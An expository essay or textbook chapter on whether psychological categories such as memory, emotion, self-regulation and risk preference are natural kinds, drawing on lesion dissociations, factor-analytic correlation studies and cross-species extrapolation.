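In a single dissociation, damage harms performance on task A but not on task B. This does not by itself show that the tasks depend on separate systems. Task A may be harder, or B may be so easy that even a badly impaired person gets full marks. Similarly, a car with a weak battery may play the radio but fail to start, because the starter motor draws far more current from the same battery.

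Researchers therefore look for a second patient with the opposite pattern, which would make a double dissociation. Suppose both tasks depended on a single resource, and more of it always improved performance on both. Patient 1 has an amount r₁ and patient 2 has r₂. If patient 1 does worse than patient 2 on task A, then r₁ < r₂. If patient 1 does better on task B, then r₁ > r₂. These can't both be true, so at least one task must depend on something else as well.

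A double dissociation shows that two tasks differ in at least one cause, but they can still have most of their causes in common. For example, one car might have a working radio but a broken starter, while another starts normally but has a silent radio because of a blown fuse. In each car, the radio and starter still share a battery.

### H.M. and the mirror

In 1953 the surgeon William Scoville operated on a young man known as H.M., who had severe epilepsy. He removed large parts of the medial temporal lobe, including much of the hippocampus, from both sides of H.M.'s brain. Scoville and the psychologist Brenda Milner described the effects in *Loss of Recent Memory After Bilateral Hippocampal Lesions* (1957). H.M. could no longer recognise the hospital staff or find his way to the bathroom, and he seemed to recall nothing of the day's events.

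Milner later gave H.M. a mirror-tracing task. *Unwrapping the mirror tracing task* (2026) describes the standard version, in which a person draws a line between the two outlines of a star while seeing it only in a mirror. The tester records how long this takes and how many times the line crosses a border. Beginners find it hard to change direction because their usual hand-eye coordination doesn't suit the reversed image. According to the textbook chapter *Introduction to Memory*, H.M. completed 30 trials over three days. He improved, although each day he did not remember doing the task before.

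The improvement also lasted. In a later experiment, charted in Macmillan's *Implicit memory without explicit memory*, he did seven trials per session on three successive days, then after a week, 15 days and nearly a year. His errors fell from one session to the next, but he never remembered the earlier sessions.

Studies of other patients suggest that H.M. was not an exception. Tranel, Damasio and colleagues tested 28 people with amnesia on rotor pursuit, in which a person tries to keep a stylus on a moving target. Fifteen had damage to the medial temporal lobe and 13 to the basal forebrain, near the front of the brain. All 28 learned the task normally compared with 66 healthy people. *Procedural Learning and Memory Rehabilitation in Korsakoff’s Syndrome* reports that nine patients with Korsakoff's syndrome, a memory disorder that often follows years of heavy drinking, also learned the task.

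It is less clear what H.M. had kept. Milner, Corkin and Teuber (1968) found that he still understood language normally, and *Motor skill depends on knowledge of facts* points out that he received spoken instructions every time he did the mirror task. He could use this knowledge while he worked and then forget having done so. His improvement therefore shows that he retained something about carrying out the movements from day to day, but not that the whole skill was independent of knowing facts.

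People automatically adjust their reaching when they see they have missed, and *Implicit Visuomotor Adaptation Remains Limited after Several Days of Training* cites evidence that this process makes performance worse in mirror-reversal tasks, even after several days of practice. If H.M. could not remember a deliberate strategy, and automatic correction worked against him, it isn't obvious how he improved. A dissociation can therefore be real even when nobody knows which process produced the spared performance.

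### Patients with the reverse pattern

The evidence so far is a single dissociation, so learning a skill might just require less of whatever amnesia destroys. In 1996, Barbara Knowlton, Jennifer Mangels and Larry Squire reported evidence against this from patients with Parkinson's disease, which reduces the supply of dopamine to the striatum, a group of structures deep in the brain. *Procedural Learning in Individuals with Amnestic Mild Cognitive Impairment and Alzheimer's Dementia* describes the striatum and the cerebellum as the main regions that researchers think support skill and habit learning.

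Participants saw combinations of cards and guessed whether each one predicted rain or sunshine. No card predicted the weather with certainty, so it was hard to succeed by memorising individual trials. Over the first 50 trials, people with amnesia improved about as much as healthy people did, but they later remembered little about the session. People with Parkinson's disease did not improve over those trials, although they answered questions about the session as well as healthy people did.

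This result rules out the idea that a single resource supports both abilities and that learning to predict the weather always needs less of it. But the study did not test mirror tracing. Concluding that the same system supports weather prediction and mirror tracing assumes that the two tasks belong under one heading, such as "procedural memory", and that grouping needs evidence too.

### One memory strength behind two tests

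Priming is a change in how people respond to something because they have encountered it before, such as identifying a blurred word faster the second time. Recognition is the ability to tell that one has encountered something before. People with amnesia often have poor recognition but seemingly normal priming, and many researchers inferred from this that the two depend on separate systems.

From 2008 Christopher Berry, David Shanks and colleagues developed a model that can produce this pattern with a single memory. Each word has a strength *f*, which is higher on average for words that the person has studied. The same *f* contributes to both responses:

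recognition judgement = *f* + noise

identification time = *b* − *s* × *f* + noise

Here *b* is a baseline time and *s* is the time saved per unit of strength. The noise in the two equations is independent and is usually much larger in the identification times.

An invented study shows why that matters. Ten patients and ten healthy people each respond to 40 old words and 40 new ones. Suppose that amnesia halves the extra strength that a word gains from study, and so halves both effects:

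- The difference between old and new words in recognition scores falls from 1 to 0.5, where scores vary from trial to trial with a standard deviation of 1.
- The difference in identification times falls from 40 milliseconds to 20, where times vary with a standard deviation of 300.

If people within each group are otherwise alike, the standard error of the difference between the groups is one tenth of the trial-to-trial standard deviation, or 0.1 for recognition and 30 milliseconds for priming. The loss in recognition is five standard errors, so researchers would almost certainly detect it. The loss in priming is two thirds of a standard error, so it would be statistically significant only about one time in ten. The researchers would probably publish a dissociation, even though both tests measured the same memory and amnesia had weakened it equally for both.

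In 2014, Berry and colleagues tested the model on people with amnesia. The participants identified pictures from fragments and then judged whether they had seen each object earlier. As the model predicted, the patients showed both less priming and worse recognition than healthy people.

Other cases are harder to explain with the model. Stephan Hamann and Squire reported in 1997 that E.P., a man with very severe amnesia, had normal priming although his recognition was no better than chance. The equations predict no priming if the words he studied gained no strength. Margaret Keane and colleagues described the reverse pattern in 1995 in L.H., who had damage to the visual areas at the back of the brain and showed poor visual priming but normal recognition. Defenders of a single system can answer that L.H. had trouble seeing the briefly presented words rather than storing them. That answer is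 consistent with the logic of double dissociation, which requires only that one of the tasks depend on something additional, but it doesn't explain E.P.'s normal priming.

### Memory systems

Most memory researchers accept that there are several memory systems. The main division is between *declarative* memory, which people can consciously recall, and *nondeclarative* memory, which shows in what they do. Declarative memory includes episodic memory, such as a cyclist's memory of the afternoon she learned to ride, and semantic memory, such as her knowledge that bicycles have two wheels. Her ability to stay upright is procedural memory, which is nondeclarative, as are priming and conditioned responses like blinking at a tone that has regularly come before a puff of air.

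Andonovski et al. (2024) explain in *Eliminating episodic memory* that a memory system is a functionally distinct structure in the brain with its own processes, forms of representation and neural basis. The psychologists Daniel Schacter and Endel Tulving required dissociations on a wide range of tasks before positing a new system, because it is fairly easy to produce a dissociation on some task.

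Michaelian points out in *Is memory a natural kind?* (2011) that memory could be a natural kind even if there are several memory systems, since the systems might still have enough in common. He proposes that kinds of memory correspond to kinds of memory system, and that two systems are of one kind only if a natural description covers both at each of three levels. They must perform the same information-processing task, use the same procedure to perform it, and implement that procedure in physically similar ways, allowing for ordinary differences between people's brains.

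Michaelian concludes that episodic and semantic memory together form a natural kind, declarative memory, because they share several features. Both make information from the past available for present use, both involve encoding, storing and retrieving it, and amnesia affects them similarly.

Michaelian thinks declarative and procedural memory fail the test at all three levels, although he is more tentative about the level of procedure. Declarative memory depends on the hippocampus and procedural memory does not. Tulving called it "awkward at best and silly at worst" to describe skills in terms of encoding, storage and retrieval. Above all, Michaelian denies that procedural memory processes information. When conditioning alters a reflex pathway, the altered pathway is enough to explain the new behaviour, so saying that it also stores a rule adds nothing. Declarative memories are different because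 people reason with them. Someone who remembers that it has been warm all week may infer that it is warm today and leave her sweater at home, and we can't explain this without mentioning what she remembers.

Michaelian therefore concludes that, if the multiple-systems hypothesis is correct, memory as a whole is not a natural kind. Single-system models of priming pose only a limited threat to this conclusion, because he already treats priming as a likely exception that belongs with the information-processing kinds of memory. His case rests on skills and conditioning, where the dissociations run in both directions. He cites evidence that people can acquire a conditioned fear without remembering the events that caused it, and can remember the events without acquiring the fear.

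### Najenson, Colaço and the broad category

Najenson, in *Different Memory Systems are Not Different Memory Kinds*, accepts that there are different memory systems but denies that this rules out memory as a general kind. He argues that researchers need to mention stored information to describe nondeclarative memory too, and that motor memory can be flexible. Handwriting is a plausible example of this flexibility. A teacher who usually writes with small finger movements can write in much the same style on a blackboard, using her whole arm. A fixed change to one reflex pathway would not easily explain this. She seems to have learned something about the shapes of letters that she can apply with different muscles.

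If so, Michaelian's argument is weaker for skills than for simple conditioning. We can explain why a reflex has become stronger without positing stored information, but this doesn't show that we can do the same for every form of nondeclarative memory. The systems might still differ in their procedures and brain locations, which would be enough to fail Michaelian's test. Najenson could reply that the test demands too much similarity, and the dispute would then resemble the one about lumping and splitting watches.

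In the widest sense of the term, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, any change in an agent's behavioural tendencies as a result of its experience might count as memory. *What Counts as a Memory?* (Colaço 2022) discusses definitions that include phenomena in worms and sea snails as well as human recollection. Colaço thinks such a definition may be a hypothesis that researchers can use while they are still finding out which phenomena belong together. In Colaço's view, critics overlook this possibility if they object that the definition includes things that aren't memory, or that its breadth proves memory is not a natural kind.

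The hypothesis has had some success at the level of cells. Michaelian grants that different memory systems share neural mechanisms, because they all change the strength of existing connections between neurons and grow new ones. He thinks this is little evidence about kinds, since neurons can change in only a limited number of ways. But a biologist studying synapses can still use a sea snail's conditioned reflex to form reasonable expectations about how connections change in a human brain, though not to predict whether a patient will remember his breakfast.

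### Declarative memory as a human kind

Even the narrower category of declarative memory may depend partly on human practices. Philosophers use the term *human kinds* for categories such as schizophrenia, which they often think human practices shape along with biology. Springle and Goldwasser (2026), in *Mental Kinds as Human Kinds*, argue that declarative memory has the distinguishing marks of a human kind. They propose understanding it both by its function and as a constructed kind, following existing accounts of other constructed kinds.

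A category with a human origin would still support inferences, as marriage does, but they might not extend as far. If the ability to report one's past depends partly on how adults teach children to talk about it, findings might not carry over to a society with different habits of conversation. Damage to the hippocampus might still impair the ability in both societies. Comparisons across cultures could test the first prediction, and studies of patients could test the second.

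### Cheng and Werning on episodic memory

If memory in general is too mixed to be a natural kind, a narrower category might still be one. *Opening the doors of memory* (Michaelian, 2015) compares three places to draw the boundary. A broad view requires only that past experience caused the present state in the right way, so it includes skills. An intermediate view also requires the person to encode, store and retrieve some content, which excludes skills but keeps memory for facts and events. The psychologist Stanley Klein defends a narrow view that also requires a feeling of reliving the past, so only episodic memory qualifies.

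Klein relies partly on R.B., a patient who temporarily lost this feeling but could still describe events from his life in detail. R.B. said of a childhood scene on a beach that it was "as if I was looking at a photo of someone else's vacation". On the narrow view, he therefore belongs with people who merely picture an event they never experienced. Michaelian thinks this draws the boundary in the wrong place, and for the purposes of inference he seems right, because R.B.'s description, unlike a daydream, is evidence about what happened on the beach.

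In 2016 Sen Cheng and Markus Werning argued that episodic memory is a homeostatic property cluster. They define an episode as a list of events in order of time, E = ⟨e₁, …, eₙ⟩, such as leaving the house, catching a bus and arriving at a party. As Andonovski (2018) reports in *Is Episodic Memory a Natural Kind?*, they hold that someone has an episodic memory of E at time t₁ if and only if seven conditions are met:

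1. E is an episode in this sense.
2. At t₁ she represents E as a succession of events.
3. At an earlier time t₀ she had a reliable experience of an episode E*.
4. E* actually happened, at or before t₀.
5. If E* happened, E would have happened too.
6. A reliable memory trace connects her experience of E* with her present representation.
7. At t₁ or later, she can use the representation to run through the events again in order.

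E and E* need not be identical, because people leave things out. The fifth condition holds if she forgets the bus, but not if she adds a fight that never happened.

Cheng and Werning propose that the mechanism holding these properties together involves cells in the hippocampus that fire in the same order as the events. The brain compresses these sequences, so events spread over several seconds can affect connections between neurons that change only when cells fire close together in time. The same cells fire again in a similar order when the person or animal is at rest. They suggest that this replay allows people to mentally go through past events.

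Andonovski objects that the mechanism fits a rival category equally well. If we drop conditions 4, 5 and 6, which tie the memory to an actual past episode, and relax the references to time in the rest, we get a wider category that includes imagining a party next week. Cheng's own model of the hippocampus also supports this category, because its cells have built-in sequences that can represent both past and future events. Finding a mechanism behind a category is therefore not enough to choose between that category and a broader one. Cheng and Werning chose theirs by analysing the concept of episodic memory, then looked for a mechanism to match.

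His second objection is that a list of necessary and sufficient conditions conflicts with Boyd's property-cluster account, which allows for exceptions. Someone may remember a wedding vividly and accurately, except that she puts the dancing before the speeches. The fifth condition, read strictly, excludes this memory because the events did not happen in that order. A psychologist would surely still want to study it as a case of episodic memory. Cheng and Werning could answer this objection by treating the seven conditions as typical rather than necessary. That would not answer the first objection, because the wider category would still have its own mechanism.

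The narrower category of episodic memory still has defenders. *Memory and the Search for Natural Kinds* again treats it as a property cluster whose uniform mechanism is hippocampal replay and the construction of scenarios. Andonovski et al. are themselves "reasonably optimistic" that specialised episodic memory processes exist.

### Remembering and imagining

Felipe De Brigard and, in later work, Michaelian place memory and imagination in the same natural kind. *Interpreting Continuism as a Mechanistic Thesis* calls this position continuism because it treats the differences between them as matters of degree. Demis Hassabis and colleagues reported in 2007 that four of five people with hippocampal damage gave sparse, fragmented descriptions when they tried to imagine new scenes, as we would expect if remembering and imagining share a mechanism. But in 2010 Squire and colleagues found that their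 patients with hippocampal damage could imagine future events normally.

Brain imaging has not settled the matter either. Gomez-Lavin, in *What's (episodic) memory good for anyway?*, suggests that episodic memory may be one aspect of a general ability to think about the past and future. Khalidi has answered that several distinct abilities, including episodic memory, might use the same neural resources. Gomez-Lavin replies that Khalidi then needs to say what evidence would count decisively against episodic memory as a separate ability, since overlap in the brain cannot if he is always free to interpret it as shared resources.

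In reply, Khalidi cites double dissociations between episodic memory and other capacities. He also notes that states that feel like reliving the past are, by and large, the ones that retain traces of it, although people sometimes "remember" an event they only heard about. He thinks a dedicated capacity best explains this correlation. The correlation is useful whether or not he is right about its cause. A lawyer who learns that a witness is remembering a car, rather than imagining one, has some evidence that a car was there. But a neurologist who wants to know how hippocampal damage will affect a patient's ability to picture a scene may do better to study remembering and imagining together.

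## Correlation studies and whether tests with the same name agree in people

Patients like H.M. are rare, and for most psychological categories nobody knows of an injury that would split them. Psychologists therefore rely more on ordinary differences between people. If two tests both measure impulsivity, people who score high on one should tend to score high on the other. If they don't, a finding from the first test is a poor guide to results on the second, even if both have "impulsivity" in their titles.

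### Agreement between tests and the one-factor model

Tests have *convergent validity* if they agree with other tests of the same construct, and *discriminant validity* if they agree less with tests of other constructs. Convergence alone is weak evidence that two tests measure the same construct. Two questionnaires on patience might correlate at 0.5 (0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one), but each might also correlate at 0.5 with a questionnaire on politeness, perhaps because some people describe themselves favourably whatever the question. Eisenberg, Bissett and colleagues (2019), in *Uncovering the structure of self-regulation through data-driven ontology discovery*, point out that without comparisons to tests of other constructs, researchers can use correlations of the same size both to defend a construct and to reject it.

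The *jingle fallacy* is assuming that two tests measure the same thing because they share a name, and the *jangle fallacy* is assuming that two tests measure different things because their names differ. *Overarching Principles for the Organization of Socioemotional Constructs* argues that both have hampered research on how people handle emotions and social situations.

The usual way to state what convergence requires is the one-factor model:

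score = intercept + loading × trait + error

In symbols, for person i and test j, this is xᵢⱼ = τⱼ + λⱼηᵢ + εᵢⱼ. If we set the average trait level at zero, the intercept τ is an average person's expected score. The loading λ is how much the expected score rises per unit of the trait η. The error ε covers everything else that affects the score, such as a lucky guess or a noisy room. In the simplest version, errors on different tests are unrelated, so the tests correlate only because of the trait.

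Once we rescale the trait and the scores to have a standard deviation of 1, the correlation between two tests should equal the product of their loadings. If four tests, A to D, have loadings of 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5, then A and B should correlate at 0.56 and C and D at 0.30, which multiply to 0.168. A and C should correlate at 0.48 and B and D at 0.35, which also multiply to 0.168. The two products are equal whatever the loadings are, so clearly unequal products are evidence that a single trait doesn't account for all four tests.

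### Emotion in the face, the body and reported feeling

Emotion researchers ask a similar question about single episodes. If fear is a state that widens the eyes, speeds up the heart and produces a feeling of dread, then fear replaces the trait in the equation. Eye widening, heart rate and the person's own report are then three tests of fear, and their results should rise and fall together. According to Barrett and Westlin (2021), part of the dispute over natural kinds is whether an observer could diagnose an emotion from a coordinated set of changes in the body, face, posture and voice.

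Barrett had already answered no in her 2006 review *Are Emotions Natural Kinds?*, because the measures agree so poorly.

Siegel, Sands and colleagues (2018) tested the bodily part of this claim in *Emotion Fingerprints or Emotion Populations?*, which compares Barrett's theory with its main rival. Barrett was one of the senior authors. On the rival view, each emotion has a bodily "fingerprint", a pattern of changes in the heart, breathing and sweat glands that varies a little but still identifies the emotion. On Barrett's view, anger is a population of varied episodes. Shouting in anger places different demands on the body from freezing in anger, so the bodily changes should differ too.

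The researchers combined data from about 200 laboratory studies, which had 8,443 participants in total, all healthy adults. In each study, an experimenter induced an emotion, for example with a film or an imagined scene, and recorded bodily activity before and during it. The table gives the average change in standard deviations, so 0.5 means a rise of half a standard deviation. An asterisk marks an average that is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

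| Induced state | Heart rate | Systolic blood pressure | Sweat responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 0.52 | 0.66 | 0.45 |
| Fear | 0.49 | 0.57 | 0.61 |
| Happiness | 0.33 | 0.37* | 0.50 |
| Sadness | 0.36 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Disgust | 0.07* | too few studies | 0.48 |
| Neutral | 0.21* | 0.32 | 0.15* |

Emotions clearly affect the body, but different emotions affect it in similar ways. A rise of half a standard deviation in a person's sweat responses could occur in anger, disgust or happiness, so it can't show by itself which one she feels. Breathing rate differed more between emotions, rising by 1.47 in anger and 0.41 in sadness, but the figure for anger comes from only five results, which varied widely.

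Results also varied within each emotion. For heart rate, differences between studies beyond sampling error accounted for about 65% of the variability in results for anger and 83% for fear. Siegel and colleagues checked whether this variation was due to whom the researchers tested, how they induced the emotion, or how carefully they recorded its effects. No group of these factors explained more than 5% of the variance for any emotion they could analyse.

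A combination of measures might still contain a fingerprint, even if no single measure does. To look for one, the researchers trained classifiers on 241 cases, each a study's average results for one induced state. The classifiers identified 76 cases correctly, or 31.5%. Guessing evenly among the six states would give about 17%, but always answering "anger" would give 31.1%, because 75 of the cases were anger.

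The classifiers' failure is weaker evidence than the averages in the table. Most studies recorded only a few bodily measures, so more than half the data were missing and an algorithm had to estimate them. Averaging over a whole study could also hide a pattern visible in individual people.

### Replies from the basic-emotion side

Robert Levenson argues, in one of several replies from defenders of bodily fingerprints, that laboratory methods may be too weak to produce the full response. A still photograph of a snake, for example, may not provoke the same reaction as a real snake. Siegel and colleagues found that more rigorous inductions did not produce systematically different results, but this doesn't rule out that nearly all laboratory inductions are too mild.

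Sylvia Kreibig reviewed 134 studies in 2010 and concluded that emotions have distinct bodily patterns. She also suggested that some emotions have subforms, such as disgust at contamination and disgust at mutilation. If she is right, the wide variation within disgust may come from mixing two categories that are each fairly uniform. Each subform could then have its own bodily pattern, but the everyday category of disgust would not, so a researcher who had studied only reactions to rotten food would have little basis for predicting reactions to a wound.

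Another reply is that classifiers have succeeded within single experiments. Stephens and colleagues in 2010, and Kragel and LaBar in 2013, each found combinations of bodily measures that distinguished the emotions they had induced. Siegel and colleagues answer that the two experiments used the same music and films but found different patterns. They add that a classifier can succeed using a pattern that no individual shows, just as the average American family had 3.13 members in 2014 although no family did. *Comparing supervised and unsupervised approaches to emotion categorization* raises the related worry that researchers choose the emotion labels, and the most typical stimuli for each, before training the classifier.

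*Dynamic autonomic nervous system states arise during emotions* partly avoids this worry. The researchers looked for bodily states that recurred at any point while healthy older adults watched five emotional clips, regardless of which emotion each clip was meant to produce. The states still clustered in some clips more than others, but everyone saw the clips in the same order, so tiredness could have contributed.

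In 2011, Heather Lench and colleagues published a meta-analysis that they took to support the view that emotions are natural kinds. *The Hundred-Year Emotion War* (Lindquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2013) disputed that reading. The problem with the bodily evidence is that Lench's team combined all physiological measures into one overall effect, which can show that sadness changes the body more than happiness does, but not that it changes the body in a different way.

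*A Bayesian Model of Category-Specific Emotional Brain Responses* reports that decades of searching for one brain region per emotion have failed. The amygdala, for example, is involved in fear but is neither necessary nor sufficient for it. The researchers instead expected each emotion to arise from interactions across networks that also serve attention and memory. An emotion could then have a recognisable pattern of brain activity even if no part of the brain serves that emotion alone.

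These results count most strongly against inferring a particular emotion from a bodily change and against expecting the bodily pattern found in one study to recur in the next. Other properties of fear, such as a tendency to avoid its source, might still generalize well.

### Self-regulation in tasks and questionnaires

Self-regulation is the ability to control one's behaviour in pursuit of long-term goals. Psychologists measure it by having people describe themselves in questionnaires and by recording what they do in tasks. In a stop-signal task, for example, a person responds to each signal as fast as possible but must hold back when a second signal follows.

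Eisenberg and colleagues recruited 522 adults online and gave them 37 tasks and 22 questionnaires. The tests covered self-regulation and a range of other traits, so the researchers could check discriminant as well as convergent validity. They extracted 129 scores from the tasks and 64 from the questionnaires. The two sets of scores were only weakly correlated, and neither could be used to predict the other, even though some tasks and questionnaires were supposed to measure the same construct, such as impulsivity. The researchers take this as a sign that jingle fallacies are widespread.

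They then analysed each set separately with exploratory factor analysis, which extends the one-factor model to several traits and estimates the loadings from the correlations. The questionnaires yielded 12 factors and the tasks yielded five. One questionnaire factor combined goal-setting, self-control, attention to the future and grit, which suggests that some of these are more alike than their different names imply. Among the tasks, choices between a smaller reward now and a larger one later formed a separate factor.

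The researchers also tested whether the factors predicted outcomes such as smoking, drinking, obesity and income. They fitted each prediction on about 90% of the participants and checked it on the rest, so that fitting quirks of the first group would not count as success. On average, the questionnaire factors explained 10% of the variance in an outcome (range 3% to 29%), while the task factors explained 1% (maximum 6%). Explaining 10% of the variance corresponds to a correlation of about 0.32 between predicted and actual outcomes, and explaining 1% corresponds to 0.10.

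The questionnaires' advantage may be overstated, because participants also reported the outcomes themselves. As Eisenberg and colleagues note, someone may call herself impulsive because she knows she drinks heavily. Her answer would then predict her reported drinking only because both describe the same behavior.

Even the successful predictions did not rely on one common trait. Emotional control was enough to predict mental health, while binge drinking was related to sensitivity to reward and several attitudes to risk. The researchers conclude that self-regulation is not a coherent construct. However, several questionnaires on impulsivity and long-term goals did group together, which also allows a narrower conclusion. "Self-control" may be projectible from one of these questionnaires to another, but psychologists should not rely on them to predict performance on a stop-signal task.

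### Risk preference

People's willingness to take risks shows a similar split between what they say and what they do in the laboratory. To find out whether this willingness is a general trait, Frey, Pedroni and colleagues (2017), in *Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits*, gave 39 measures to 1,507 healthy adults. The measures included statements about their own attitudes to risk, reports of how often they did particular risky things, and behavioural tasks such as choosing between lotteries.

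*Risk preference as an outcome of evolutionarily adaptive learning mechanisms* reports average correlations of 0.08 to 0.20 between measures of risk preference of the same sort, and 0.03 to 0.13 between measures of different sorts. Frey's group at the University of Basel also reports that the behavioural measures agreed poorly even with one another.

Frey and colleagues nevertheless found a general factor, which they called R. It emerged from people's stated attitudes and extended to how often they took real risks. According to *Brain–Behavior Associations for Risk Taking Depend on the Measures Used*, R accounted for 61% of the explained variance, and seven narrower factors, covering areas such as health, traffic and money, accounted for the rest. The 61% is a share of the variance the model explained, not of all the differences between people's scores. If the whole model explained 40% of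 those differences, R would explain 0.61 × 0.40, or about 24%.

R was also stable, with a correlation of 0.85 between scores six months apart in 109 participants. A later analysis of 358 measures, *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, found that stated attitudes and reported frequencies were nearly as stable as major personality traits, while behavioural measures were much less stable. A bank that asks a customer about her attitude to risk can therefore expect a similar answer next year, but it shouldn't expect to learn much from how she once played a lottery game.

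### Unreliable tests

The low stability of behavioural tasks suggests an obvious objection to all these weak correlations. Two tests might measure the same trait but include so much noise that they barely agree. The *reliability* of a test is the proportion of the variance in its scores that comes from real differences between people rather than from error. If errors on the two tests are unrelated,

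observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of test 1 × reliability of test 2)

For example, suppose that two traits truly correlate at 0.6, and that the tests for them have reliabilities of 0.5 and 0.6. The square root of 0.5 × 0.6 is about 0.55, so the observed correlation will be about 0.33. Measurement errors spread out the scores on each test but don't make the two sets of scores vary together, so they lower the correlation. A researcher who knows the reliabilities can divide 0.33 by 0.55 to recover 0.6.

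The objection applies particularly to tasks because experimenters often prefer ones that affect almost everyone in the same way. A task that slows nearly every participant by about 50 milliseconds is good for showing that the effect exists but poor for ranking people, because the real differences between them are small compared with the noise.

In Eisenberg and colleagues' data, average reliability was 0.45 for tasks and 0.80 for questionnaires, based on 150 people who took all the tests twice. Unreliability shrinks a correlation by a factor equal to the square root of the product of the two reliabilities, which here is 0.6. A true correlation of 0.5 between a typical task and a typical questionnaire should therefore appear as about 0.30, which would be hard to miss with 522 participants. Unreliability can explain why the observed correlations were smaller than the true ones, but probably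 not why there was so little relationship. The same is true of risk preference, where correcting the average correlations between measures of different sorts would only double them, to between 0.06 and 0.26, even if every measure had a reliability of only 0.5.

Combining tests is another way to reduce noise. If k equally good tests have an average correlation of r, the reliability of their total is kr / (1 + (k − 1)r). Sixteen tests with an average correlation of only 0.2 therefore give a total with a reliability of 3.2 / 4, or 0.8. This helps explain how Frey and colleagues could find a stable factor behind such low correlations.

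Eisenberg and colleagues benefited from the same effect. Their five task factors had an average retest correlation of 0.82, close to the 0.86 for the questionnaire factors, yet they predicted almost nothing about people's lives. Noise in the outcomes can't fully explain this either, because the questionnaires predicted the same outcomes better. The tasks seem to measure something real and stable that has little to do with drinking, smoking or income.

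A correlation corrected for unreliability may be too high. If a person's patience really changes between two sessions, a retest counts the change as error, and the correction may raise the correlation too much. If a bad mood affects both questionnaires that someone fills in one afternoon, the errors in the two are related, and the observed correlation may already be too high before the correction.

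### A common factor and a common mechanism

Four tests can fit the one-factor model even if no single mechanism produces all four scores, because quite different causal arrangements can produce the same correlations. A good fit is therefore not enough to establish the shared mechanism that Boyd's account of kinds would require.

Suppose people have 100 small, uncorrelated skills, and each test draws equally on 50 of them, chosen at random. Any two tests will share about 25 skills, half of what each uses, so they will correlate at about 0.5. A one-factor model in which every test has a loading of 0.71 predicts almost exactly these correlations, because 0.71 × 0.71 is about 0.5. A psychologist could therefore find a strong general factor even though no single ability lies behind it. She might discover this by training people in one skill, because scores would rise on only about half the tests.

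The things the tests measure might also affect one another, as poor sleep and low mood may in depression. *Uncovering the structure of self-regulation*, a study of German primary-school children, treats self-regulation as a network of connected skills. It notes that critics have faulted factor models for assuming an unobserved common cause.

Factors also depend on which tests a researcher includes. Psychologists usually treat stopping speed in a stop-signal task as a measure of inhibition. Eisenberg and colleagues found that it shared a factor with estimates of the time people spend perceiving a signal and making a response, excluding the time they spend deciding. They suspect that without those estimates, they would have found a separate stopping factor and called it response inhibition, even though the correlations between the stopping scores would have been the same.

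A low correlation also doesn't prove that two abilities have separate mechanisms. Among houses on the same electricity supply, lamp brightness need not correlate with how fast the kettles boil, because the voltage is the same in every house and any differences come from the bulbs and kettles. A power cut would still stop both. Similarly, two mental abilities might depend on one brain structure that works about equally well in all healthy people. Their test scores would then show no correlation among these people, but an injury to the structure would damage both abilities. Correlations are evidence about what makes people differ, which may be only a small part of what makes an ability work.

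### Mapping overlapping constructs

Some psychologists now hope to find jingle and jangle fallacies by comparing the wording of tests. *Escaping the Jingle-Jangle Jungle* (2025) proposes using large language models to place constructs in a shared "semantic space". A model converts each questionnaire item into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that items with similar meanings get similar lists. For example, "I act on impulse" and "I do things without thinking" should have similar embeddings. If two scales with different names have nearly the same embeddings, they may measure the same thing.

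Wulff and colleagues applied the method to thousands of items and hundreds of scales. They found that they could use the embeddings to predict how measures were related in real data and to pick out misleading labels automatically. This could save a good deal of testing, but the method may succeed mostly by detecting repetition, since people tend to answer similar questions in similar ways. It also can't easily compare questionnaires with tasks, where Eisenberg and colleagues found the widest gap, because a stop-signal task has no items for people to agree or disagree with.

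*Measuring processes of change in behavioural interventions* linked 131 scales and subscales to a standard list of the mechanisms through which treatments might change behaviour. They matched about five mechanisms on average, and one matched 28. For example, tests that an earlier scheme had linked simply to "goals" matched five categories, including how important a goal seems and how a person sets one. If a patient's score on such a test rises after treatment, her therapist can't tell which of these has changed.

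## Comparative studies and the use of human psychological terms for machines

A test that works well in people may measure something else, or nothing, in a rat or a chatbot. For instance, a chatbot can fill in an anxiety questionnaire whether or not it has any feelings to report. Researchers still apply categories such as memory, anxiety and deception to animals and machines, usually because some behaviour looks similar. Whether findings about people also hold for those animals or machines depends on what else they share with people.

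### The extrapolator's circle

Suppose a toxicologist finds that a chemical causes liver cancer in rats and wants to know whether it does the same in people. The finding carries over if the same mechanism operates in both species. But to find that out, it seems she must study the mechanism in people, and if she could do that fully, she would not need the rats. The philosopher Daniel Steel called this problem the *extrapolator's circle* in *Across the Boundaries* (2008).

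Steel's solution is to compare only part of the mechanism. The toxicologist traces all the steps in rats, then checks people only at the steps where the species are likely to differ. One of his examples is aflatoxin, a poison produced by some moulds, which readily causes liver cancer in rats but not in mice, because mouse livers are better at neutralising its harmful form. To find out whether people respond more like rats or mice, the toxicologist can study that step in human liver tissue without exposing anyone to the poison.

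Steel also recommends checking late steps. An early difference that affects the outcome should leave some trace later, so a match at a late step can make many earlier checks unnecessary. This assumes that the chemical has no route to cancer that bypasses the checked step, and that the toxicologist knows roughly where differences tend to occur. Toxicologists know a good deal about how the livers of mammals differ, but nobody has comparable knowledge about how people and language models differ, so it is hard to say which steps could safely go unchecked.

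### Cognitive homology

Common descent often gives biologists another reason to extrapolate. A human arm, a cat's foreleg and a bat's wing are *homologous*, meaning they are versions of one body part inherited from a common ancestor. A dolphin's flipper and a shark's fin are *analogous*. They look alike because both animals swim, but only the flipper contains finger bones.

Krickel and Goddu, in *Cognitive Ontology in Terms of Cognitive Homology*, propose sorting mental capacities in the same way. Because fossils do not preserve thoughts, Krickel and Goddu rely on how a capacity develops in each individual. They borrow the idea of a *character identity mechanism*, a developmental process that a trait requires and that no other process can replace. In insects, one such mechanism involves the gene Ultrabithorax. If researchers switch the gene off, a forewing grows where the hindwing should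 be. The gene therefore helps determine which wing develops, rather than details such as its colour.

Krickel and Goddu argue that two species have the same capacity if and only if the same mechanism produces it in both. For mental capacities, this mechanism includes learning as well as changes in the brain. Human grammar and birdsong may meet this condition. Babies babble and young songbirds practise, both need to hear adults early in life, and some neurons involved in song learning resemble cells in the mammalian cortex. Krickel and Goddu leave open whether these similarities are enough. *Individuating Cognitive Characters* (2024) applies a related approach to abilities that researchers first defined in humans and then studied in other animals, such as episodic memory in scrub jays.

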